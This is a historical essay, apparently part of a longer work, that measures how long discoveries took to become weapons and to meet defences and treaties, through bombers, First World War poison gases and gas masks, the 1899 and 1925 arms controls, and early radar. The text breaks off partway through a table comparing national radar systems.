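# How long it took to turn scientific discoveries into weapons, and to defend against them

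## How to date a discovery, a weapon and a defence

Many weapons rest on an earlier scientific discovery, often made for another purpose. Some discoveries became weapons within a few years, while others took decades. A few defences appeared within days, others took decades, and there is still no complete defence against nuclear weapons. The main episodes since the nineteenth century are poison gas, radar, codebreaking, nerve agents, the atomic bomb, biological weapons and software exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software). If artificial intelligence speeds up research, this history is the obvious baseline for estimating how much time defenders and governments would have. It is usable only if the dates mean the same thing in every case.

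Discoveries, weapons and defences are harder to date than they seem. The aeroplane took six, eight or 128 years to become a bomber, depending on which events one counts as the discovery and the weapon.

### The dates and the intervals between them

The discovery date is when someone first identified and understood the scientific fact or substance that a weapon depends on. If a chemist makes a compound without noticing what it does, that does not count as the discovery. The recognition date is when a person or body able to act on the discovery saw that it could be a weapon. The person or body could be an inventor, an officer or a ministry, but usually not a novelist.

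We count a weapon as ready once it works, even if no one has used it against an enemy. We record its first use in war separately, because a finished weapon can stay in storage for years.

A countermeasure is a technical or organisational means of reducing the weapon's effect, such as a mask, an antidote, a jammer or a patch. Its date is the day the people who need it have a working version, because a single prototype protects hardly anybody. A control is a law, treaty, inspection system or agreed restraint that limits making, holding or using the weapon. Its date is the day it comes into force, which may be years after it is signed.

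Write D for the discovery date, W for the day the weapon is ready, C for the countermeasure in general issue and L for the control in force. Then:

- weapon lag = W − D
- countermeasure lag = C − D
- control lag = L − D
- undefended period = countermeasure lag − weapon lag = C − W

The undefended period, in the last line, does not depend on D, the discovery date. Two historians who disagree by a century about D will compute different lags from the same evidence, but they will agree on the undefended period, which makes it the more reliable number. The recognition date splits the weapon lag into the years before anyone with the means to act saw a possible weapon in the discovery and the years it then took to build one.

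Any of these intervals can be negative. The undefended period is negative if a defence is in general issue before the weapon is ready, and the control lag is negative if governments ban a weapon before anyone has invented it.

### The aeroplane as a bomber

The discovery dates from 17 December 1903, when Wilbur and Orville Wright made the first successful powered flights. The date when people recognised the military use of aircraft is less clear. Zenko (2011), in *Airpower Turns 100*, points to H. G. Wells, who predicted in 1901 that a successful aeroplane would come "very probably before 1950" and that armies would apply it to war at once. Wells was in no position to act on this, but the US War Department had already put $50,000 into a piloted flying machine by Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, in 1898. According to Linda Hall Library's *Langley's Aerodome*, the machine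 crashed into the Potomac River in October 1903 and again in December.

The Wrights then made their own offer in a letter of 18 January 1905, reprinted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The First Airplane Offer* (2002), which proposed the aeroplane for "scouting and carrying messages in time of war". The War Department took it for a crank letter and replied that the machine had not reached the stage of practical operation. In May 1905 Wilbur was still offering "a practical machine for use in war at once", able to carry two men and fuel for fifty miles, according to his letter to an engineer friend (*Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*).

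For the aeroplane as a bomber rather than a scout, a better recognition date is 30 June 1910, when the aviator Glenn Curtiss flew over a lake in New York State and dropped short pieces of lead pipe at a ring of flags that stood in for a battleship. Fifteen of the seventeen pieces hit. Military observers watched, and one admiral concluded that the trial gave the commander of a well-ordered ship no cause for "the slightest uneasiness", according to American Heritage's *1910 Seventy-five Years Ago* (1985). *Scientific American* agreed that October, arguing that an aeroplane could carry too little, and would have to fly too high, for its bombs to affect a campaign.

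On 7 January 1911, six months after the lead pipes, Lieutenant Myron Crissy of the US Army dropped a live bomb from a Wright biplane onto a target in San Francisco. It is the first live bomb dropped from an aeroplane in the RAF Museum's chronology, *World Aviation in 1911*. Crissy had designed it for the purpose. According to HistoryNet, it was pear-shaped, weighed six pounds, was filled with bullets and black powder, and had two sticks on the front to keep its nose down. If that is the ready date, the weapon lag is seven years and three weeks, nearly all of it before recognition. The aeroplane itself had to improve in those earlier years, since the Wrights' best flights of 1904 lasted five minutes.

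A stricter definition of a weapon could exclude Crissy's bomb and count only aircraft built specifically for combat. Gropman's *Aviation at the Start of the First World War* notes that no country had yet built one in 1914, so by that definition the weapon lag is more than ten years.

The first use in war came on 1 November 1911, when the Italian pilot Giulio Gavotti threw four grenades at Ottoman camps in Libya. Accounts of even this famous event differ. Zenko says Gavotti was flying at three to four hundred feet and most of the grenades burst in open desert. The next day's *Manchester Guardian*, quoted by the history blog Airminded (2011), reported that the pilot descended to within 2,000 metres and that all four bombs exploded "in the midst of the Turks". Gavotti said the fourth landed on a different oasis. The sources agree on the day, which is enough to calculate the lag.

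### Moving the starting point

The relevant discovery might instead be human flight, which is much older. Benjamin Franklin watched two Frenchmen rise over Paris in a hydrogen balloon on 1 December 1783. In a letter dated 16 January 1784, in the collection *Experiments with Balloons, 1783*, he calculated that five thousand balloons could land ten thousand soldiers behind a prince's defences. He had therefore recognised a military use less than seven weeks after the flight.

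Bombs took longer, with a weapon lag of about 65 years if the first attempt counts as a weapon. In July 1849, during the Austrian siege of Venice, the artillery officer Franz von Uchatius used a steamer to launch unmanned balloons carrying shrapnel bombs on timers. Airminded's *The first air bomb* (2009) reports that a newspaper summary of Uchatius's own letter mentions two balloons, while a later history gives figures as high as two hundred, and that the siege lasted another five weeks. Almost nobody outside Austria noticed, and bombing cities from the air "had to be invented all over again".

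Here is what happens to the aeroplane's lag as the start moves.

| Starting point | Date | Years to Crissy's test bomb | Years to Gavotti's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed hydrogen balloon over Paris | 1 December 1783 | 127.1 | 127.9 |
| Langley's unpiloted aircraft flies | 6 May 1896 | 14.7 | 15.5 |
| Wrights' powered flights | 17 December 1903 | 7.1 | 7.9 |
| Wrights offer a machine "fitted for practical use" | 18 January 1905 | 6.0 | 6.8 |

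Under the definition above, 1903 is the right starting date for the bomber, because a bomber that its pilot can steer depends on controlled powered flight. The Venetian bombs were carried by drifting balloons, so they count as a separate weapon with its own lag. There is still a reasonable case for 1905, when the airplane had become useful, so anyone quoting a weapon lag should say which starting date they used.

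### Guns and treaties that came first

Gunners were shooting at aircraft long before aeroplanes existed. Austrian artillerymen fired at a French observation balloon at Maubeuge in June 1794 and missed, according to Guttman's reply to a HistoryNet reader. During the siege of Paris in 1870, the Prussian army ordered a gun designed to shoot at balloons, and Krupp delivered it within weeks. The 36-millimetre gun could turn full circle and point almost straight up. StrategyPage's *Short Rounds* credits it with shooting down one balloon, on 12 November 1870. Krupp was making guns against airships by March 1908, according to the newspaper report *Aerial Warfare*. When the firm showed such guns at a Frankfurt fair, the buyers were France, England and Russia, Germany's likely enemies, according to the radio series The Engines of Our Ingenuity.

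The gun of 1870 should not count as the countermeasure, although counting it would make the countermeasure lag minus 33 years and the undefended period about minus 40. Werrell, in *Archie to SAM*, a history of ground-based air defence, finds that Prussian guns destroyed only one of the 66 balloons that left besieged Paris. Aeroplanes were even harder to shoot down. They moved in three dimensions, shells took several seconds to reach them and could not be steered in flight, and the equipment of the day was inadequate for finding or tracking them.

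Ottoman troops in Libya mounted a 90-millimetre Krupp gun on a high-angle carriage in the spring of 1912, within months of Gavotti's attack. It missed at first but later hit several aeroplanes, and the Italians responded by flying at 4,500 feet instead of 2,000. But this was a single improvised gun. Werrell counts 18 anti-aircraft guns in the whole German army at the outbreak of war in 1914, with the other powers worse off, and 480 in the defence of Great Britain in November 1918, alongside 376 aircraft. General issue therefore came between those dates, which gives a countermeasure lag of between ten and a half and fifteen years, and an undefended period of between three and a half and eight. Dating the defence from the first anti-aircraft gun, rather than from when defenders had enough of them, would have lowered both figures by more than forty years, making them negative.

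The offence-defence balance is how easy or expensive it is to attack compared with defending against the attack. It measures effort, whereas a lag measures time, so a defence can be in general issue and still take more resources than the attack. Werrell cites one estimate that German air raids tied down eight times as many British resources as the German airmen used.

The law came earlier still. At The Hague in July 1899, governments agreed to a five-year ban on dropping bombs or firing projectiles from balloons "or by other new methods of a similar nature" (ICRC, *Declaration (IV,1), to Prohibit, for the Term of Five Years, the Launching*). The ban bound the parties only in wars among themselves. It entered into force on 4 September 1900, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives*. Measured from the Wrights'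 first flights to that date, the control lag is minus three years and three months.

This early control expired on 4 September 1905, six years before Gavotti took off. Governments drew up a replacement in 1907, but flying machines had improved by then. The legal scholars Schindler and Toman, in notes accompanying lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (XIV) on Explosives from Balloons, 1907*, write that this progress made the great powers more reserved. Of those powers, only Britain and the United States ratified the replacement. The party list in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration prohibiting the discharge of projectiles and explosives from balloons* (1907) does not include Italy, and it shows that the Ottoman Empire signed without ratifying, so the ban covered neither side in Libya. The same list gives 27 November 1909 as the date the declaration entered into force, which makes the control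 lag just under six years. UK Parliament's *International Declaration Prohibiting the Discharge of Projectiles and Explosives from Balloons* (1907) gives a date two months later, 26 January 1910.

A control lag thus needs a note on which states the control binds. Governments readily renounced bombing from the air while none of them could do it well, and most of the states that later did it did not join the agreement.

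### Famous cases, unfinished lags and secrets

Memory and scholarship both favour discoveries that quickly became working weapons, such as the atomic bomb. A list of successes makes the typical delay look short, and it cannot show how many discoveries never became weapons. Office of Net Assessment's *Technological Innovation During Protracted War* (2015), a study for the US Defense Department, notes that histories of the atomic bomb tend to cover one country or a few, and that one of them omits Japan's small, unsuccessful programme. Early aviation also has forgotten failures. Gropman mentions that the French ordered an aircraft from the inventor Clément Ader in 1890 and set aside the equivalent of $100,000, but the result never achieved controlled flight. Aircraft first dropped bombs in war 21 years after that order, but only eight years after the Wrights succeeded. Studies that cover many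 weapons at once reduce the bias towards successes, though the lists they rely on may still contain some of it.

Some lags have no end date yet. The declaration of 1907 was to last until a third peace conference, which never met, so it is formally still in force, but France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia have never joined. As of December 2026, the control lag for a ban on bombing from the air that binds all the great powers of 1907 was therefore at least 122 years. Statisticians call such an observation censored. If three lags are 5 years, 10 years and at least 80 years, leaving out the unfinished one gives an average of 7.5 years, which is far too low. Treating 80 as final gives an average of about 32 years, which is still too low because the third lag has not ended. The median is 10 years however long the third lag lasts, so the median is usually the safer figure when some lags are unfinished.

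Secrecy distorts the dates. In December 1905, Wilbur Wright hoped to sell the aeroplane "as a strict secret" and favoured "complete suppression" of the brothers' correspondence with the War Department (Wright 1905, *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*). He first flew before the public in France in 1908. An observer who trusted only public demonstrations would date the invention to that year and find that the aeroplane became a bomber in about three years instead of eight. A hidden discovery makes the weapon lag look too short, a hidden weapon makes it look too long, and a hidden countermeasure makes the undefended period look too long. Secrecy can also lengthen the real delay. The Office of Net Assessment study found that too much of it slowed work on both radar and the atomic bomb, because people who needed one another's results did not have them.

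## Poison gas and the gas mask, 1812 to 1925

Poison gas took about a century to go from discovery to weapon, but soldiers had a first crude defence within two weeks of the first large attack. The British chemist John Davy made phosgene in 1812, and the German army first used it against British troops in December 1915. Chlorine, the gas used in the first large attack, was discovered earlier, since phosgene is made from it. The discovery of mustard gas is harder to date. *A 39 Year mortality study of survivors exposed to sulfur mustard agent* lists early syntheses in 1822 and 1860 and a first reliable method in 1886, which are 95, 57 and 31 years before the gas was first used as a weapon in July 1917.

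Gas warfare in the First World War required no new science. *Science and War*, a Time article from the outbreak of the Second World War, counts 36 gases used in the First, all of them already known chemicals. It calls their use in battle "not a scientific but a manufacturing problem".

### What was missing before 1915

Manufacturing explains only part of the delay. Governments had recognised gas as a possible weapon by July 1899, when delegates at The Hague agreed that their countries would not fire gas projectiles at one another. The first large attack came nearly sixteen years later. The historian Simon Jones (2015) writes in *Understanding chemical warfare in the First World War* that Germany, France and Britain all did some research in the meantime.

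By 1914 German alkali works were producing large quantities of chlorine for peaceful purposes, according to the British gas officer and chemist Auld (1918) in *Gas and flame in modern warfare*. The military need arose a few months into the war, when the fronts settled into trench warfare and the armies ran short of conventional ammunition. *Overall View of Chemical and Biochemical Weapons* treats those two problems as the immediate stimulus for gas warfare.

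The first attempts used irritants and failed. In October 1914 the Germans added an irritant to shrapnel shells, but the British-Indian troops under fire did not notice it. In January 1915 they fired tear gas at the Russians near Bolimów in Poland, where it was too cold for the liquid to vaporise. Britain adopted its own tear gas that month. The discoverer of the British gas claimed that the War Office was convinced it worked only after a small boy earned a shilling by standing in a trench full of it. In April the British government was still considering whether the gas was legal.

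The only thing still missing was a decision to use gas. In late 1914 the chemist Walther Nernst suggested experimental work on chemical agents (Fitzgerald, 2008, *Chemical Warfare and Medical Response During World War I*). Fritz Haber, who directed a chemical research institute in Berlin, then proposed letting chlorine drift from cylinders over the enemy's trenches. Two senior commanders objected on moral and military grounds, but Erich von Falkenhayn, the chief of the general staff, ordered a trial at Ypres in Belgium. Auld guessed that the Germans made the decision around Christmas 1914. He had no German records, and assumed that they had needed four months to prepare, as the British later did. If he was right, building the weapon took about four months of the century-long weapon lag.

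The cylinders were in the trenches more than three weeks before the attack, so the weapon was ready by about the end of March 1915. While the Germans waited for the wind to change, shells hit some of the cylinders, and the leaking gas killed three German soldiers and injured fifty. At least two deserters warned the French of the attack and showed them simple masks, but earlier gas attacks had achieved so little that the warning made no difference.

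On the afternoon of 22 April 1915, the Germans released about 150 tonnes of chlorine north of Ypres. French and Algerian troops, who had no protection, fled and left a gap about four miles wide. The attackers advanced two and a half miles by nightfall, but they had no large reserve to exploit the gap. Jones puts the dead at between 800 and 1,400 and traces the often-repeated figure of 5,000 to Allied propaganda. Scientists for Global Responsibility's *A partial list of poison gas preparation and usage* lists only 350 deaths.

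### Pads in eleven days, hoods in six weeks

The Germans attacked again two days later, and Canadian troops quickly received orders to hold cloth soaked in water or urine over their faces. On 3 May, eleven days after the first attack, the British army issued 30,000 cotton pads soaked in sodium bicarbonate, with goggles, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Hypo Helmet*. The bicarbonate neutralised some of the chlorine before it reached the lungs. But a soldier had to hold the pad over his nose and mouth, which made it hard to do anything else, and there were only enough pads for a small part of the army.

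The Black Veil Respirator followed within a month of the first attack, according to the Australian War Memorial's *Small box respirator*. It was a pad of treated cotton waste that the soldier tied around his face, which left his hands free. But it did not stay in place well, and a loose pad lets in unfiltered air.

Captain Cluny Macpherson, a medical officer from Newfoundland, solved that problem by covering the whole head. His Hypo Helmet was a flannel bag with a window, soaked in a chemical solution, and the soldier tucked the bottom into his collar. All British and Canadian troops in France had one by 6 June, 45 days after the first attack. The window was fragile and fogged up, the chemicals irritated the skin and eyes, and the helmet made it hard to aim a rifle. Men also got headaches, probably because the hood had no valve and their own carbon dioxide built up inside.

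How well the first pads worked is disputed. Jones credits them with helping British soldiers to hold off nine more chlorine attacks during the month-long battle. But when the Germans gassed Hill 60 on 5 May, two days after the first issue, 90 men died in the trenches or on the way to treatment. Another 207 reached the nearest dressing stations, and 58 of those died, according to the British official history quoted in *Chemical weapons in World War I*. In all, 148 of the 297 men counted died, or about half. Because many men could still die even when the pads helped to hold the line, 6 June is a better date than 3 May for a working countermeasure in general issue. By that measure, the undefended period lasted 45 days from the first attack, or about ten weeks from the day the cylinders were in place.

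Several things made this defence quick. Auld noted that protective chemicals were easy to find because chlorine reacts readily with other substances. The first masks also took little industry to make, and the Canadian War Museum's *Small-Box Respirator* describes how civilian volunteers sewed them by hand. The attackers had already solved part of the problem, and Macpherson built his prototype around a captured German helmet. Gas that drifts with the wind endangers the side that releases it, and the wartime digest *Selections and Abstracts* reports the physiologist Leonard Hill's view that an army could not use such a gas unless it could protect its own men.

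Protection from bad air was also an old industrial problem, and mining had prompted the earliest respirators. In 1825 John Roberts developed a leather hood for firefighters that drew air through wool and a wet sponge, and later models added charcoal, according to *Advanced Research and Development of Face Masks and Respirators*. When the United States prepared for gas warfare in 1917, its Bureau of Mines, which already worked on noxious gases and breathing apparatus, offered technical help. These devices do not count as an earlier countermeasure, because the soldiers at Ypres had none of them, but they gave the designers of 1915 known principles to start from.

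Retaliation took much longer than defence. The British cabinet agreed to retaliate five days after the first attack, but the army could not release chlorine until 25 September, at Loos in northern France, 156 days after Ypres. The Germans had expected the Allies to lack the industry to retaliate at all.

### Phosgene and the box respirator

Phosgene is much more poisonous than chlorine, and harder to notice. Victims could inhale a fatal dose without much coughing, and the symptoms might not appear for hours. British chemists anticipated its use. By July 1915 they had picked out phosgene and hydrogen cyanide as the most likely candidates from a list of possible gases that at one point exceeded 70, according to Jones in *Edward Harrison, who gave his life developing protection against poison gas*.

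In mid-November the army issued a new version of the hood, the P Helmet, with a different chemical treatment and a valve for breathing out. The Germans attacked the British with phosgene a month later, on 19 December. The attack caused more than 1,000 casualties and 69 deaths, according to Scientists for Global Responsibility, and Jones credits the new helmet with defeating it. But strong concentrations of phosgene still got through. The PH Helmet of January 1916 had an extra chemical and worked better, but all the wearer's air still passed through a layer of cloth that could hold only a limited amount of chemical.

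Edward Harrison, an analytical chemist known for exposing fake medicines, had started work on an alternative to the hood in July 1915. He put the chemicals in a box, at first an adapted army water bottle, and connected it to a face mask with a hose. The War Office preferred to keep improving the hood. The main technical problem was that the filter granules crumbled into dust that choked the wearer, but hardened granules no longer stopped the gas. After 49 attempts, Harrison found a mixture that worked.

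He had a working respirator by the end of 1915. The army gave 200,000 of a large version to artillerymen and machine gunners between February and June 1916. *Gas Mask Development During WWI*, a timeline by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, dates the Small Box Respirator to April 1916, but the army began issuing it to everyone in August, and every man at the front had one by about January 1917. Inventing the respirator therefore took roughly six months, and making and distributing it took another twelve. A tear in the hose let in poisoned air, and mobile stations had to inspect and repair the masks. But when a new gas appeared, chemists could change the contents of the box instead of designing a new mask.

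The undefended period for phosgene is about thirteen months if the box respirator is counted as the first working defence, or minus one month if the P Helmet is, since the helmet came before the weapon. The thirteen-month figure is more useful because it covers the time when the Germans could still overcome the standard British mask by using more gas.

### Mustard gas

The box respirator protected the lungs and eyes so well that the Germans turned to a different kind of weapon. On the night of 12 July 1917 they fired 50,000 mustard gas shells into Ypres. Mustard gas is an oily liquid that evaporates slowly and burns the skin as well as the eyes and lungs. It has little smell and hardly hurts at first, so many soldiers did not realise they needed their masks. The casualty clearing stations (field hospitals behind the front) admitted 2,143 men after this first bombardment, and 95 of them died.

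British chemists tested mustard gas on cats in 1916 and rejected it because it did not kill enough of them. The Germans had similar doubts and did not foresee the large skin blisters that made the gas so disabling. Both sides were looking for a lethal gas and underestimated what injuries lasting weeks would do to an army.

A mask could not protect the skin. Of 67 early patients, 53 had used their gas helmets, according to a report by their doctors reprinted in *Wisdom from the past*. These cases show that wearing a mask was not enough, but not that masks were useless, since men who were fully protected would not have been in the hospital. British researchers found that a thick suit coated with oils and resins would protect the skin, but no soldier could march and fight in it. The Americans issued treated cotton suits to medics and gunners. British troops got no equivalent before the armistice,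 according to *Terror Weapons*, a paper by Edgar Jones of King's College London (reprinted by the Western Front Association, 2022). Armies relied instead on hot showers, clean uniforms and avoiding contaminated ground.

Haber reportedly warned that Germany should use mustard gas only if it was sure of winning within a year, because the Allies would be making their own by then and Germany could not replace enough contaminated uniforms. American forces were using mustard gas by June 1918, eleven months after Germany first used it.

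The table treats each weapon as ready on the date it was first used against British or French troops, which slightly overstates the time from discovery to weapon and slightly understates the time from weapon to defence.

| Gas | First attack | Weapon lag | Defence in general issue | Undefended period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine | 22 April 1915 | more than 102 years | Hypo Helmet, 6 June 1915 | 45 days |
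| Phosgene | 19 December 1915 | about 103 years | Small Box Respirator, about January 1917 | about 13 months |
| Mustard gas | 12 July 1917 | 31 to 95 years | no practical skin protection for British troops by November 1918 | at least 16 months |

Each new gas left soldiers unprotected for longer than the last. Mask designers had far more experience and money by 1917 than in April 1915, so the delays probably grew because the later gases were harder to defend against than chlorine, which came first.

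### What the casualty figures measure

British hospital records suggest that gas masks helped lower the death rate among gas casualties. Hospitals in France admitted 71,942 gas casualties from 1915 to 1917, of whom 3,226 (4.5%) died, and 113,764 in 1918, of whom 2,673 (2.3%) died. Edgar Jones attributes the decline to better respirators and better treatment. He also reports that 24 of every 100 chlorine and phosgene casualties died before the box respirator was introduced, compared with 2.5 of every 100 mustard gas casualties.

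These numbers are weak evidence about masks, because the gas changed along with the protection. Mustard gas caused about 120,000 of the 180,100 British gas injuries. At a death rate of 2.5%, that accounts for about 3,000 deaths, or half of the British total of roughly 6,000. The other 60,000 casualties then had a death rate of about 5%. A shift from phosgene to mustard gas could therefore have halved the overall rate even if every soldier had kept his old mask. The break between 1917 and 1918 does not separate the two effects either, because the box respirator had reached the whole army about a year before it and mustard gas had appeared six months before it.

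The rate at the casualty clearing stations rose from 3.6% in December 1915 to 19.6% in August 1916, even as the army was replacing one helmet with a better one. More phosgene, the limits of the helmets and poorly trained medical staff all contributed. Doctors were still bleeding most gassed patients, which later research found harmful in some cases.

Deaths per casualty also do not measure a mask's main benefit, which is keeping men from becoming casualties. If a mask prevents mild and severe cases in equal proportion, the death rate among the remaining patients does not change. Hospital figures omit men who died in the trenches, as 90 did at Hill 60, and include many who were frightened rather than poisoned. More than 2,500 British soldiers went to hospital as gas cases after Loos, where their own chlorine blew back on them. Two-thirds were more terrified than badly hurt, and the gas reportedly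 killed seven.

Nobody tested a new mask properly by comparing deaths per man exposed before and after its introduction, with the same gas and the same method of attack. The attackers' behaviour is better evidence. Auld dates the last German gas cloud against the British to August 1916, the month when general issue of the box respirator began. From then on the Germans relied on gas shells, on irritants that got through the filter and made men pull off their masks, and finally on a gas that attacked the skin. Gas also remained useful against masked soldiers because having to wear masks for hours tired them and made them fight badly.

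Totals for the whole war are even less certain. Jones estimates about 18,000 deaths from gas and Fitzgerald about 90,000. *Gas warfare*, in 1914-1918-online, gives a total of 496,000 killed and wounded for France, Germany, Britain and the United States, but says that only general estimates exist for some countries.

### The declaration of 1899 and the Geneva Protocol

A control on gas weapons was in force more than fourteen years before Ypres. At The Hague in July 1899, governments agreed to prohibit the use of "projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating ...", according to the text published by the ICRC. Like the balloon declaration from the same conference, this declaration applied only to wars among the parties and took effect on 4 September 1900, according to the Dutch government's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the use of projectiles*. It stopped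 applying to a war if a state outside the agreement joined either side. Britain joined the agreement on 30 August 1907, according to its notice to the Dutch government, published by the FCDO (1907).

The declaration's wording left two gaps. The German shells of October 1914 were technically legal because they carried shrapnel as well as an irritant, so spreading gas was not their only purpose. Cylinders in trenches were not covered because they were not projectiles, though the Western Front Association's *Apparatus Of Gas Warfare* attributes Germany's choice of cylinders to a shortage of shells. The legal distinction soon stopped mattering, since by 1916 both sides were firing lethal gas shells, which the declaration plainly covered.

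Jones argues that the declaration may have made things worse, because the Allies saw the chlorine attack as a betrayal as well as an atrocity and gave up their own restraint within days. This is plausible for Britain, where the cabinet had worried about the legality of tear gas just before Ypres. But the Allies also had a strong military reason to copy a weapon that had just broken their line, and would probably have done so even without the declaration.

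After the war, the Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany to have chemical weapons. A wider treaty negotiated in Washington never took effect because France objected to its rules on submarines. By 1925 the old declaration was defunct, and nothing limited gas warfare or the trade in the chemicals, according to Arms Control Law's *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (2015). That year the United States proposed an export ban at a Geneva conference on the arms trade. France suggested a ban on use instead, and Poland had that ban extended to bacteriological weapons, as *Primary Documents* recounts.

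The resulting Geneva Protocol, signed on 17 June 1925, closed the gaps left in 1899. It covers poisonous gases and "all analogous liquids, materials or devices", which includes gas cylinders as devices and mustard gas as a liquid. The Trench's *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2026) interprets the phrase as a definition of chemical weapons as people then understood them. The Protocol entered into force on 8 February 1928, according to UNODA's *1925 Geneva Protocol*, nearly thirteen years after Ypres. But it bound each state only from the day that state deposited its ratification, and the United States, which had proposed the original ban on exports, did not ratify until 1975.

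The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical weapons but allowed states to make and keep them. Britain reserved the right to ignore the ban if an enemy broke it first, and NTI, a nuclear security organisation, says the Protocol in practice banned only first use. States did not agree to ban possession until the Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993. The Protocol also did not provide for inspections. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Japan used it in China.

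The armies of the Second World War did not use gas against each other on European battlefields, but it is hard to credit the Protocol for this. Jones thinks gas had proved less effective than other weapons. Grunden and Tuovinen (2025), in *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, call the treaty "only a qualified success" and suggest that deterrence and the practical drawbacks of the weapons may explain much of the restraint. The treaty left the stockpiles in place, so a government that feared retaliation would have behaved the same way as one that obeyed the law.

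## Radar and codebreaking, 1904 to 1945

Armies used gas to attack, and masks followed, but governments first built radar to warn them of bombers and broke ciphers to learn an enemy's plans. Radar and codebreaking still gave one side an advantage that the other wanted to remove, so the same kinds of dates apply to them as to weapons. A working radar network or a readable cipher counts as the weapon, and whatever blinds the radar or secures the cipher counts as the countermeasure.

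German engineers took about five months to recover from the British countermeasure that blinded their radar in 1943. They never fully fixed the weaknesses in the Enigma cipher machine, and their enemies read its messages, with interruptions, from 1933 until 1945.

### A ship detector with no buyers

A radar set sends out radio waves and picks up the echoes from metal objects. *German Naval Radar* (Sieche, 1999) traces the principle to the physicist Heinrich Hertz, who showed in indoor experiments in 1886 that electrical conductors reflect radio waves. On 30 April 1904 the German engineer Christian Hülsmeyer patented a device that used these reflections to detect ships. Its transmitter and receiving screen turned together, which gave the ship's direction (Deutsches Patent- und Markenamt, *Verfahren, um entfernte metallische Gegenstände mittels elektrischer Wellen einem Beobachter zu melden*,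 2010).

Hülsmeyer demonstrated the device in Cologne on 17 May 1904, and IEEE Milestones' *Evidence for the success of Hülsmeyer's demonstrations on 17 May 1904* reprints a local newspaper's report from the next day. He gave a second demonstration in Rotterdam in June. The shipping companies admired the device but bought nothing, and the radio firm Telefunken turned down his patents.

The Office of Net Assessment puts this down to a lack of money and need, since ships could already warn one another by wireless. Two engineers who studied the device blame the technology. Colin, in *Radar Innovation and Proofs from C.Hülsmeyer*, finds that the known tests show detection only at very short range. Bauer (2004), in *Hülsmeyer's early radar commitments*, concludes that the technology of the time eventually forced Hülsmeyer to give up. The engineers' explanation is more convincing, because a detector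 that finds a ship only when it is already close does little to prevent a collision. Radar later became urgent as a way to detect bombers, but nobody dropped a live bomb from an aeroplane until 1911.

In 1886, Hertz established the scientific fact that radar depends on. Britain had a working radar network in September 1939, so the lag from discovery to weapon was about 53 years, or 35 if counted from Hülsmeyer's 1904 patent.

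### Chain Home

Military researchers noticed the effect several more times before anyone acted on it. In 1922 two engineers at the US Naval Research Laboratory, A. Hoyt Taylor and Leo Young, got promising results with ships, but the Navy Department doubted that the method would work on moving vessels. In 1930 they noticed that aeroplanes disturbed the signal in a distant receiver. In Germany, Rudolf Kühnhold of the navy's signals research division suggested in April 1933 that very short radio waves might locate ships and perhaps aircraft.

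British radar grew out of an inquiry into a death ray. In 1934 Air Ministry researchers concluded that they could not get adequate warning of an air attack without new ideas. A committee under the chemist Henry Tizard first met on 28 January 1935, and one of the ideas it explored was a beam of radio energy that could disable an aircraft or its crew. The radio scientist Robert Watson Watt found that this would take far too much power and asked his staff what else might help. They remembered that Post Office engineers had once received an unexpected radio echo from a passing aircraft. His colleague Arnold Wilkins wrote a proposal for detecting aircraft by such echoes on 12 February, a test succeeded before the end of the month, and the Air Ministry provided £12,300. The British recognition date is therefore February 1935, and only the last four and a half years of the 53-year lag went into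 building the network.

Early experimenters transmitted continuously, and the transmitter drowned out the faint echo. The solution was to send short pulses and listen in the pauses. Pulses also give the distance, because radio waves travel at a known speed. If the echo returns after a time t, the object is at a distance of

d = ct / 2

where c is the speed of light and the 2 accounts for the trip out and back. An echo that takes a thousandth of a second comes from an aircraft about 150 kilometres away. Taylor and Young switched to pulses in 1933, and the German firm GEMA had a pulsed technique by 1935.

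Chain Home, the British network of radar stations along the coast, had five stations by autumn 1938 and 18 by the outbreak of war in September 1939. By then the radar contracts had reached £10 million. The network was poor at finding low-flying aircraft because of its long wavelength, planned at 13 metres, so from December 1939 the British added Chain Home Low, which used a shorter wavelength.

Warnings from the stations were useless until they reached the fighter pilots. In August 1936 the Royal Air Force began experiments at the Biggin Hill airfield to test how well ground controllers could direct fighters to a bomber. The air force expected the experiments to last a few months, but they took two years because nearly every step worked badly at first: removing contradictory reports, plotting tracks, choosing a squadron and guiding it to the target. Scientists worked alongside the officers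 and changed procedures as well as equipment. By 1939 a plot could travel from a radar station to headquarters and out to the local control rooms in as little as four minutes, during which a bomber flying at 200 miles an hour covers about 13 miles.

### Microwaves

For a radar beam of a given sharpness, the size of the antenna is proportional to the wavelength. An American set tested in April 1936 used a wavelength of about ten metres and an antenna nearly 250 feet long. At ten centimetres, an antenna of about two and a half feet would produce the same beam and fit on an aircraft. Researchers in several countries knew this in the 1930s, but nobody could generate enough power at such short wavelengths.

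Two scientists at the University of Birmingham solved the problem with the cavity magnetron, a small device that produces powerful microwave pulses, though they did not really understand how it worked. A British mission took one to the United States in September 1940, and the US government soon set up a large civilian laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to exploit it. The laboratory produced 150 radar systems during the war. German researchers had been the first to explore these wavelengths systematically, but officials ended the work in January 1939 in favour of longer waves. Germany lacked a strong enough transmitter and was short of technical staff.

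Small radars mattered most at night. When German bombers attacked Birmingham in November 1940, a hundred British aircraft were in the air, but the Germans lost only one bomber, in an accident. In January 1941 the RAF flew 198 sorties for every German aircraft it shot down. After it introduced a better airborne radar (still using longer waves) and ground stations that could guide a single fighter, it needed only 47. The Office of Net Assessment credits this system with ending the German night offensive that spring. The system did increase German losses, but Germany was also moving its bombers east to attack the Soviet Union in June.

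### Better sets in Germany, a better system in Britain

In 1939 the German and American prototypes were better than almost all British sets. German radars had finer resolution, were sturdier, and came in more types. Chain Home was already obsolete. The table, drawn from the Office of Net Assessment study, compares how the four countries turned a laboratory effect into a defence.

| Country | Researchers first detect an aircraft | Sets in service | Use of the warnings |
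|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | February 1935 | 5 stations by autumn 1938, 18 by September 1939 | A central room combined all reports and passed them to fighter units |
| Germany | 1936 | 8 early-warning stations under construction in autumn 1939 | Each air district handled its own reports, over lines built for ground observers |
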